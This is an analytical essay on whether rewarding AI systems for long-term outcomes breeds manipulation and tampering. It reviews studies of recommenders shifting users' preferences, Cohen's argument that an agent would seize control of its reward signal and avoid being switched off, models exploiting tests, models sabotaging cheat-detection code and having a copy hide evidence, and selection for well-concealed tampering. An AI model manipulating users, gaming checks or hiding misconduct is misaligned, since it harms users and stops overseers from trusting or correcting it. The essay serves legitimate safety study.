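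Banning every change in what people want would be too strict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, accept changes that come from good arguments or evidence. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. By that standard, the explanation about strength is legitimate if it is true and the user can weigh it. But applying the standard requires knowing how the influence worked, which the rating doesn't record.

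A long wait before the rating is risky because it gives an agent that is still working more time to change the user's tastes, expectations or memory of what they asked for. For example, suppose an assistant talks with a user every week and can lower their expectations by 0.05 points each time. If the user rates the result by how far it exceeds their expectations, this adds only 0.05 points to a rating after one week but 2.6 points after a year, which may be more than the assistant could gain by giving better advice.

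This assumes that the influence lasts. If it wore off within days, delaying the rating would help when the adviser had stopped talking to the user, because the user would have time to recover. But an agent that talks to the user every week could keep renewing the influence. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) notes that little is known about whether the effects of manipulative AI language persist.

### When the training method reveals an incentive

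A system can also improve its score by changing which people it serves. Krueger and colleagues consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can learn to predict better, or it can make its users more predictable by driving away the unpredictable ones or narrowing everyone's interests. They call this auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. The idea is closely related to performative prediction, but they ask when training leads a system to find and exploit this way of improving its score.

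An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. If training rewards only the current click, the recommender never gets credit for having made next month's users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they built very simple tests to see what would reveal it. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
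|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect. Defecting is the desired behaviour in this test, because cooperating means giving up reward now to make the world more favourable later.

Simple learners trained only on the current reward almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The reward had not changed, but learners that had acted to improve their own later rewards did better at selection time, so their copies spread.

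Comparing results over a longer period only partly explains this effect, because the effect also occurred when selection took place after every move. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so cooperation is correlated with high rewards even over one step. In three of five runs without any population, the same correlation distorted the estimates of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action.

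In the simulated news service, users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and those who liked the top article came back more often, so some drift was built in. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit their influence on users.

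Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefits of its actions would go to another learner. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

The simulation is too artificial to show how much real recommenders change their users. The result about training methods is more useful, because companies also select among versions of their systems. Even if a company trained an assistant only on immediate rewards, keeping the version with the most satisfied users each quarter could favour versions that make users easier to satisfy.

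### Whose preferences should count?

If a person's preferences change during the year, developers have to decide which ones to use. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat this as a choice between formulas. Let R(a, z) be the value that someone in state of mind z places on the system's action a. The state of mind starts at z₀, is zₜ at step t, and ends at z_H after H steps. (They use a different letter and let R depend on the situation as well.)

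| Preferences used | Total to maximise | How developers might collect them | Example that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σₜ R(aₜ, z₀) | Write down the user's criteria at the start | The reluctant poet |
| Current | Σₜ R(aₜ, zₜ) | Ask for a rating at every step | The conspiracy theorist, over three or more steps |
| Final | Σₜ R(aₜ, z_H) | Ask for one rating of everything at the end | The conspiracy theorist, even over one step |

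In the conspiracy theorist example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates the idea of being shown them, so he values it at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single exposure converts him, after which he values being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

With current preferences, leaving Bob alone for two steps earns 20, while showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 100. The longer the system works with Bob, the more it gains by converting him. With final preferences, a single exposure earns 100 instead of 10, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion. Therefore, a single rating at the end of the year, the simplest way to reward consequences, is especially vulnerable to a system that can change the rater.

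Following people's initial preferences protects Bob but not Derek, whose example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Such a system can also trap people in their existing beliefs. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he gets the system, it will keep him believing in them and try to reconvert him if he starts to have doubts.

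Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about current preferences. They assume that a person has two possible states of mind, that only the system can cause the change from one to the other, and that the change is permanent. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, the system's best strategy over a long enough period is to cause it, however unpleasant the change is at first.

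Measuring outcomes over longer periods can also remove bad incentives. Clickbait gets more engagement today but makes users distrust the service later. A recommender that considers only the next click chooses clickbait, but one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. Waiting therefore discourages influence that people come to regret, but it also gives the system an incentive to influence people in ways they will come to approve of.

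It is sometimes a good sign when a person comes to approve of how a system influenced them. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After it nudges her and she exercises, she is glad it did and wants to be nudged in future, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but any formula that uses only those numbers must give both cases the same verdict.

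The paper compares eight formulas. The most cautious permits a course of action only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having no system. For both Bob and Diana, the only course it permits is doing nothing. The examples are invented and use convenient numbers, so they show that each formula can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better measurement wouldn't prevent these failures.

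### Targeting the people who reward it

In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model got higher ratings by singling out the users who rewarded harmful encouragement, even when they were only 2% of all users. Suppose such encouragement raises the rating by 1 point for those users and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. Encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96 points, but encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.02. Training can reinforce this targeting however small the group is, if the model can recognise its members. In these experiments, the model could still recognise them when their descriptions didn't call them gullible.

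Another of their simulations comes closer to changing the judge. Users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since few people would report only good effects. But it illustrates a problem with waiting for the user to act, because the model learned to steer users towards whatever action would put them in a good mood.

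Obvious safeguards worked poorly. Ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the booking simulation, the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

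All of this happened within one or two exchanges. The researchers also tried training over as many as 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments so far don't show that longer periods produce more manipulation.

Later experiments have tested manipulation on real people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* summarises one by Sabour and colleagues, who gave AI advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen badly, that increase would raise the figure to between 56% and 67%. In another study, with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model tries to manipulate people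 doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. These results make it more believable that real people could be manipulated as the simulated users were, but the hidden objective came from the researchers, not from training on feedback.

### Rewarding only some of the effects

Developers could try to remove the system's reason to change people's preferences, rather than decide which preferences are best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving a system credit only for effects that don't pass through a protected variable, such as a person's political beliefs. They call such a variable delicate because it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it.

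The calculation replaces the protected variable's actual value with the value it would have had if the system had taken some default action:

credit for an action = reward with the action and the default preferences − reward with the default action and the default preferences

In one illustration, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If the person's position is the protected variable, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

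The agent doesn't try to keep the person dry, however. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. This flexibility is intentional, since an assistant should respond when its user's tastes change for other reasons. But the method removes only the motive for influence and doesn't prevent influence that happens as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the simulated news service. They selected the best recommenders by scoring each one as if users' interests had followed a default course. In the three defaults they tried, interests stayed fixed, drifted according to a simple rule, or developed under random recommendations. All three slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. None stopped it, because users still grew more interested in whatever they saw, and an accurate recommender shows them the same topics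 repeatedly. If the articles someone finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, a recommender with no incentive to change anyone will still radicalise them.

### Can anyone separate the paths?

Developers first have to choose what to protect. In the news service, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the recommenders earn credit for making users more loyal, because the researchers considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. But a real assistant might win loyalty by making its user dependent on it. And if developers protected a student's interests, a language tutor would get no credit for inspiring a love of Spanish.

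The default also brings back the problem of whose preferences count. If it keeps the user's interests fixed, the system works for the person they used to be. Letting interests develop as they would have without the system seems fairer, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this default would still lead Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

Estimating the effects is even harder. Suppose an article on Monday makes a reader more loyal and also changes their interests, and both affect what they click on Friday. To reward the recommender correctly, developers need to know what the reader would click if they had the new loyalty but the interests they would have had without the article, and no real reader has that combination. Showing the article to a random half of readers reveals its total effect, but doesn't separate the effect of loyalty from the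 effect of changed interests. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify these separate effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. A simulator can calculate them, but then the reward depends on the simulator's assumptions about how people change.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to model how users' preferences change, using records of what users had seen and chosen. In a simulation, their model predicted these changes almost as well as one given the true rules. They then penalised recommenders for moving users away from how their interests would develop under random recommendations. By their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than one optimised only for the next choice, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one.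 But the users were simulated, and the method assumes that developers already know how preferences lead to choices. Nobody has a comparable model for an assistant that talks to people about their health or career for a year.

Measuring whether people's preferences have changed at all is more practical. A developer could give the fitness assistant to a random half of applicants and ask both halves a year later how much they care about getting fit. If 40% of those with the assistant had stopped caring, compared with 15% of those without it, the assistant would be responsible for roughly 25 of those 40 percentage points. Someone would still have to read the conversations to find out whether the assistant had given users good reasons to stop caring or worn them down.

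## Does rewarding outcomes teach systems to tamper with the measurement?

Without changing its user's goals, a fitness assistant could still earn a good score by changing what the tracker records, as in Byrnes's paint shaker example. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a general reason why a system would look for such a trick. They argue that an advanced agent can't tell from ordinary experience whether its reward depends on the world or only on the reading, so it has reason to find out and then take control of the reading.

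### The box and the camera

Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. He imagines a box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the problem of choosing a good measure. A camera films the box, and software passes the number to an AI agent as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions raise the reward, and at least two explanations fit everything it has seen:

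- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

By Bayes' rule, new data change the odds between the two explanations as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(data | camera explanation) / P(data | box explanation)

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both explanations give the data the same probability, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change however long the agent works. The same is true of an agent rewarded for a patient's blood pressure a year later, if the clinic's file has always been accurate.

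The agent can find out what determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, because the camera physically delivers it. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what is in front of the camera and stopping anyone from clearing its view.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how plausible the agent finds the camera explanation and how long it expects to keep earning rewards. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, a controlled camera would give 1, and the test costs one step of honest work. If p is the probability of the camera explanation and T is the number of steps left after the test:

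expected gain from testing = p × 0.4 × T − 0.6

At a probability of 1%, the test pays if more than 150 steps remain. At one in a million, it takes 1.5 million steps.

This calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught, which Cohen considers decisive. If people saw the agent tampering, they would switch it off, and it would lose all later rewards. He therefore expects a rational agent to avoid visible tampering until it can take control of whatever people would use to stop it.

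One of the podcast's hosts suggests putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a new explanation, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has marked it as invalid. Because this explanation is more complicated, enough such training might make the agent dismiss it. Cohen would like researchers to investigate this. He has less hope for using other AI systems as guards, because if they also work for rewards, the agent can offer to secure theirs as well.

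### Six assumptions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, and Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* describes an exception to each.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do | A program that does one narrow task and never has to work out a new goal |
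| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more | A pessimistic agent, which assumes the worst plausible result of anything new |
| It isn't strongly biased against the camera explanation | A chess program, for which "I win by checkmate" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| It can test the two explanations cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or has stopped learning |
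| Some available course of action would give it control of the reading | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, whose rewards end before the door opens |
| It can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | A system no more capable than the people overseeing it |

Cohen thinks few developers will accidentally build an agent that violates at least one of the six assumptions. Even using deliberately optimistic estimates, he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without regard to his argument would do so. That figure is a personal judgement. The fifth assumption is especially hard to assess because it rests on the difficulty of proving that an agent with many possible actions can't do something.

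The fourth assumption matters most for rewarding consequences. A system that learns from a year's results has to give weight to rewards a year away, so it has time to make up for any reward it loses by running a test. Cohen is much less worried about an agent that considers only the next hour, though he warns that it might break the clock that ends the hour. The rest of the argument also applies to approval. An assistant rewarded when its user says "perfect, that's great" could learn that it only needs the microphone to pick up those words.

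### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

The best-known objection comes from Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that rewards only strengthen whatever produced the rewarded action, so a robot rewarded for fetching pizza might come to value pizza, or fetching things, without valuing the reward signal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses the reward over doing the task when it can't have both. He later added that the essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the system directly instead of having it plan with a learned model of the world.

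Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to watch the score, form a theory of what raises it and act on that theory. Whatever the agent ultimately values, this amounts to pursuing reward. Turner's side could reply that people do the same in a new game without caring about the score afterwards.

A second objection is that evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible. Cohen says that evolution is slow and works only through lives that people actually lead. Sperm banks are too recent for humans to have evolved in response to them. A training process with a good model of the world could generate imagined cases like this and correct the agent's behaviour in advance.

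Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that see their score and keep learning from it while they work. It applies less to a chatbot that receives no rewards after training. But Turner's objection is also weaker for language models than for a robot trained from scratch. Language models have already learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about the grader if that reasoning happens to earn a high score.

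### Drawing the incentive

The argument so far concerns agents in general. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows how to check a particular design with a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond comes from something that can affect it.

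For a medical assistant that advises patients with high blood pressure, the diagram has one square, for the assistant's advice. Two chains of arrows lead from it to the reward:

advice → patient's blood pressure → cuff reading → reward

advice → how the patient uses the cuff → cuff reading → reward

The developers want the assistant to earn its reward by improving patients' health, but it can earn the same reward by, for example, advising patients to repeat the measurement until the number looks good.

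A system can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal chain from one of the system's decisions to one of its rewards. How the patient uses the cuff lies on such a chain, so tampering with it might increase the assistant's reward. If a nurse takes every reading and the assistant can't affect how, that chain is broken and the incentive disappears. Waiting a year before the reading leaves the chain intact, so the incentive can remain.

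A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect. Patients might ignore the advice about the cuff, or repeated readings might make no difference to the average. The diagram may also be incomplete. If the developers don't realise that the assistant can influence the nurse, they will leave out that arrow and wrongly conclude that the design is safe.

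Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the information that goes into a reward function from tampering with the function itself. In their example of the first kind, a simulated agent earns rewards for the diamonds its camera detects in a goal area. The camera covers four squares, and the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on the lens. It earns the most by filling all four squares with pictures and then looking at the goal area.

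In their example of the second kind, the reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. Visiting the user would correct it, but the agent can also change the settings itself. An ordinary agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge future results by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from a more generous one later. But an agent that knows its future self will follow the new function still has a reason to prevent changes, so it avoids the user, keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

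This does nothing to protect the camera. To address that, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are. An agent that has stuck a picture on its lens may still know there is no diamond behind it. Cohen calls this approach unworkable in general because people would have to give the agent a perfect model of the world. That seems too strong, since Everitt and colleagues allow for unknown environments if observations sometimes reveal real progress. But the reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. This is much the same problem as finding out what a model knows about the diamond in the vault, which existing detectors can't do reliably.

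### What models do with automatic checks

Programming is the best place to look for evidence, because developers often reward models for passing tests. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early experiment, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly blatant ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist. When they then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, it changed that code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. This showed that tampering could emerge without specific training, but the model is long out of date.

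Exploits became much more common in later models. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research engineering tasks. It did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research engineering tasks. METR thought this explained most of the difference, although those tasks may also have been harder.

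*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or exploiting the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. The rate should be lower on ordinary tasks, where a model can succeed honestly.

By 2026, models were cheating often enough to disrupt measurements of what they can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

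| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. But the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, which shows how much a developer could be misled by a training process that can't detect the cheating and rewards it as success.

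The evaluation doesn't show that rewards for passing tests caused the behaviour, because METR tested a finished model and didn't compare different ways of training it. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve the account before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

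In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This resembles the step in Cohen's argument where the agent investigates the source of its reward. But studying the scorer doesn't show that the agents valued the score for its own sake, since a model might also do this to find out what the task requires.

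### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on tests can also learn to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave in ways the researchers hadn't trained it to. It became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developers' aims, and when asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

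The researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks worked, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training has these effects. It does show that the damage from a flawed check can extend beyond the task. After standard safety training on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

One successful remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model kept cheating, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to break rules more generally only when cheating is forbidden. If so, developers can limit the other misbehaviour without finding every flaw in their tests.

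### Fewer exploits, or better hidden ones?

Developers have reduced some kinds of cheating. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, reported that Claude Opus 4 wrote special-purpose code to pass tests 67% less often, on average, than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the model brought cheating close to zero but could also make honest work harder. Making the tests read-only prevented the model from editing them but did not stop every other exploit.

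These improvements are useful, and they weaken any claim that automatic checks inevitably produce models that cheat at every opportunity. But detected cheating can fall either because the model cheats less or because it hides its cheating better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and shared examples. In some of those incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Penalising tampering that is discovered late could add to this problem.

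Another reply is that exploiting a flawed test is very different from taking control of the reward. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction. If a reward function mistakenly gives a high score to some real state of the world, an agent can collect that score without interfering with any sensor or code. For example, a program that handles only the inputs in a test suite exploits a gap in the tests, which is different from rewriting the test results.

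Both make a bad program look good, but they provide different evidence for Cohen's argument. Training could have strengthened a habit of writing for the tests in a model that isn't pursuing a high score. Researchers could check by basing the score on some other record instead of the tests. A model with the habit would keep writing for the tests, while one pursuing the score would target the new record.

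Cohen's theory doesn't predict the open cheating seen so far, either. By his account, an agent that cared about its long-term reward and could be switched off would try not to look suspicious. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is easier to explain by learned tricks and poor judgement about what the task allows, so it gives little support to his forecast of a takeover. But learned tricks are enough to make an outcome reward unreliable. For example, if an assistant falsifies a blood pressure reading out of habit, the patient's high blood pressure still goes untreated.

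### Are human raters harder to cheat?

Models can also exploit approval training by flattering the people who rate them, as the GPT-4o update showed. Flattery doesn't work on an automatic test, but once a model finds a flaw in the test, it can exploit that flaw every time. A human reviewer may notice that a program contains only the expected answers.

For example, suppose a model that tries to solve a problem properly succeeds 40% of the time, and the test result and the reviewer's verdict are both correct whenever it does try properly. It could instead copy the expected answers into its program, which always passes the test but gets past the reviewer only 30% of the time. Or it could write a wrong program that is hard to read, which always fails the test but gets past the reviewer 50% of the time.

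| What the model does | Reward from the test | Reward from the reviewer | Reward if both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Copies the expected answers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Writes a confusing program | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Either signal alone rewards some form of cheating more than honest work, but requiring both makes honest work the best choice. This works only until the model finds a trick that satisfies both, such as hiding the copied answers in a confusing program. If the reviewer accepted that program half the time, the trick would earn an average reward of 0.5, which is again more than honest work would earn.

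Two experiments described earlier compared these kinds of reward directly, and in both, rewards based on better information about the outcome produced better results. Wen and colleagues compared training on true correctness with training on imitations of human judgement, and Liang and colleagues compared immediate feedback with hindsight. But neither experiment gave the model a way to alter the record of the outcome, so they can't show which kind of reward leads to more tampering. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same access to files and tools, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for reviewers' ratings. Separate investigators would then have to check the work using evidence that neither copy could change.

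## Does a longer delay before judgement select for longer-term deception?

Suppose investigators discover that a system faked its results six months ago, and developers give that behaviour a low reward to make it less common. This training could produce a system that doesn't fake results, or one that fakes them only where nobody will find out. The further back developers look, the longer the second kind of system has to keep up its deceptions.

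### One penalty, two lessons

A commenter made this argument in an online discussion of an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who doubt that AI systems will be much better than people at long-term planning. The commenter imagined a business that wants an AI system to write good code. The business could have people read the code and judge the system's reasons for writing it that way, or it could run the code, monitor the computing resources it uses and see what users say in the first hour. The commenter expects the second test to work better, especially once reviewers can no longer follow the system's decisions. But judging the code by these results also rewards a system for hiding signs of trouble, altering logs, and faking or destroying user reports.

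The commenter wasn't very worried about small cases of this, but made a "wild guess" of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. The greater concern was how a business might respond. Months later, it might notice that users hadn't come back or that someone had faked the resource figures, and train the system on those incidents as examples of what not to do. The system could then learn either of two rules:

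- Don't tamper with the measurements.
- Don't tamper with the measurements in any way that people will later discover.

Both rules avoid every penalty the business has given, so the business can't tell from its records which one the system learned. To follow the second rule, the system has to consider what investigators might find next month or next year. The business only wanted code that worked, but its corrections have given the system a reason to plan far ahead. The commenter compares this to overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples without learning the general rule behind them.

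### Five rounds of correction

Selection could have the same effect even if nobody trained on the incidents. In the commenter's illustration, 95% of systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever it helps them immediately. The other 5% have long-term goals and avoid tampering that people would catch. Suppose each round of correction halves the weight of the short-term tamperers and never catches the long-term ones. After n rounds, the long-term tamperers' share is:

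share = 5 / (5 + 95 × 0.5ⁿ)

This comes to 63% after five rounds and 98% after ten.

The calculation leaves out systems that never tamper. The table includes them by reducing the starting share of short-term tamperers, while long-term tamperers still start at 5%.

| Starting share that never tampers | Never tamper, after five rounds | Long-term tamperers, after five rounds | Short-term tamperers, after five rounds |
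|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| 1% | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| 5% | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 45% | 87% | 10% | 3% |

The corrections never penalise honest systems or long-term tamperers, so the ratio between the two stays the same however many rounds there are. If honest systems start out nine times as common as long-term tamperers, they remain so.

Developers usually adjust one model instead of choosing from a large population, so these shares are better understood as the chances that training produces each kind of behaviour. Nobody knows what those chances are. The ratio of long-term tamperers to honest systems could also change if hidden tampering earned more or less reward than honest work. With a 10% advantage per round, the ratio would be 6.7 times as high after 20 rounds. If the effort of concealment instead put tamperers at a 10% disadvantage per round, the ratio would fall to about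 an eighth of its original value.

### Is a longer wait worse?

The illustration assumes that long-term tamperers are never caught, so the length of the wait doesn't affect them. More realistically, careful concealment delays discovery. In the earlier example, people had a 10% chance each month of discovering a hidden fault, or 1% if someone concealed it. The table applies those figures to careless and careful tampering respectively.

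| Wait before the check | Careless tampering still hidden | Careful tampering still hidden | Advantage of careful over careless | Advantage of honest over careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 99% | 1.1 times | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 28% | 89% | 3.1 times | 1.13 times |
| 5 years | 0.2% | 55% | About 300 times | 1.8 times |

A longer delay strongly favours careful tampering over careless tampering, as the commenter feared, but it also gives honest work a growing advantage over both. The deceptions that survive a five-year delay will be better hidden than those that survive a month, but there will be fewer of them.

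A long delay before judgement is most dangerous when honest work has little chance of earning the reward. If a system can't meet a sales target honestly, it can earn the reward only by tampering, and a longer delay selects for careful tampering over careless tampering. The longer delay also gives honest work no advantage over tampering that leaves no trace.

### How good would the concealment have to be?

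Ben Edelman replied that businesses would have to ignore the problem the commenter was describing. He thought they could if everything seemed to be going well, but only if the systems were extremely good at hiding their tampering. Hiding it almost without fail sounded difficult to him, even for a superhuman system. He expected some of the damage to become visible and alarm people.

He also considered a world where everyone accepts the danger is real, but companies keep rewarding outcomes because they would otherwise lose to competitors. It seemed to him that the tampering would have to be concealed just as well in this world, because company leaders would have to believe it wouldn't hurt their profits.

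Edelman thought much depends on who suffers the damage. Most of the harm from burning fossil fuels falls on people other than the polluter, so the polluter has little reason to stop. He thought using a misaligned AI system would be more like employing a dishonest worker or keeping shoddy accounts, which can seriously hurt the company itself. He expected companies to act once their profits suffered, though he said he was very uncertain about how much of the harm they would bear.

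The original commenter agreed that tampering would almost certainly affect profits, and didn't expect systems to be very good at it until training made them so. But a company can stop a visible problem without fixing its cause. Suppose tampering costs a company $1 million a year. Penalising the known tricks costs $50,000 and removes 90% of the loss, while finding and fixing the cause costs $2 million. Once the company has penalised the known tricks, only $100,000 a year of visible loss remains, so fixing the cause would take 20 years to pay for itself.

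Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each treatment makes sense on its own but together they breed resistance. On this view, when a system gets caught, people conclude that the training method needs improvement, apply more of it and see fewer failures, so systems don't need to hide perfectly or agree to protect one another.

Edelman's argument gets some support from Cursor's decision to change Composer's reward once it noticed the model's tricks, but those tricks were easy to see in usage figures. The argument is weaker for damage that falls on customers or appears after a company has moved on to another model.

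The original commenter thought things had a good chance of working out. Developers would probably adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. If none existed, the commenter expected competition to favour companies willing to keep penalising whatever they caught. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether developers can find the cause of tampering with a reasonable amount of time and money, and neither side's argument settles that.

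### Goals that outlast the reward

A system that hides tampering for a year because its reward arrives after a year might have no reason to keep hiding it afterwards. It would be more troubling if training produced a system with a goal that extends beyond any reward it has received.

*Two concepts of an "episode"* (Carlsmith) defines the incentivized episode as the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because nothing after 1 July has affected any update. Later corrections can extend it to about eleven months if, for example, developers resume training in December to penalise tampering that happened in January.

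This period isn't always the one developers intend. Calling each chatbot conversation an episode doesn't guarantee that training ignores its effects on the next one. Keeping the versions of a model that do best later can also reward planning ahead, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Carlsmith notes, however, that this kind of selection may be much weaker than the training updates themselves.

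Training can also produce a goal that it never specifically rewarded. Suppose a model earns rewards for collecting as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour for those ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so no update favours the shorter-term goal. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected people for their effect on the world in a trillion years, even though some people try to influence the very distant future.

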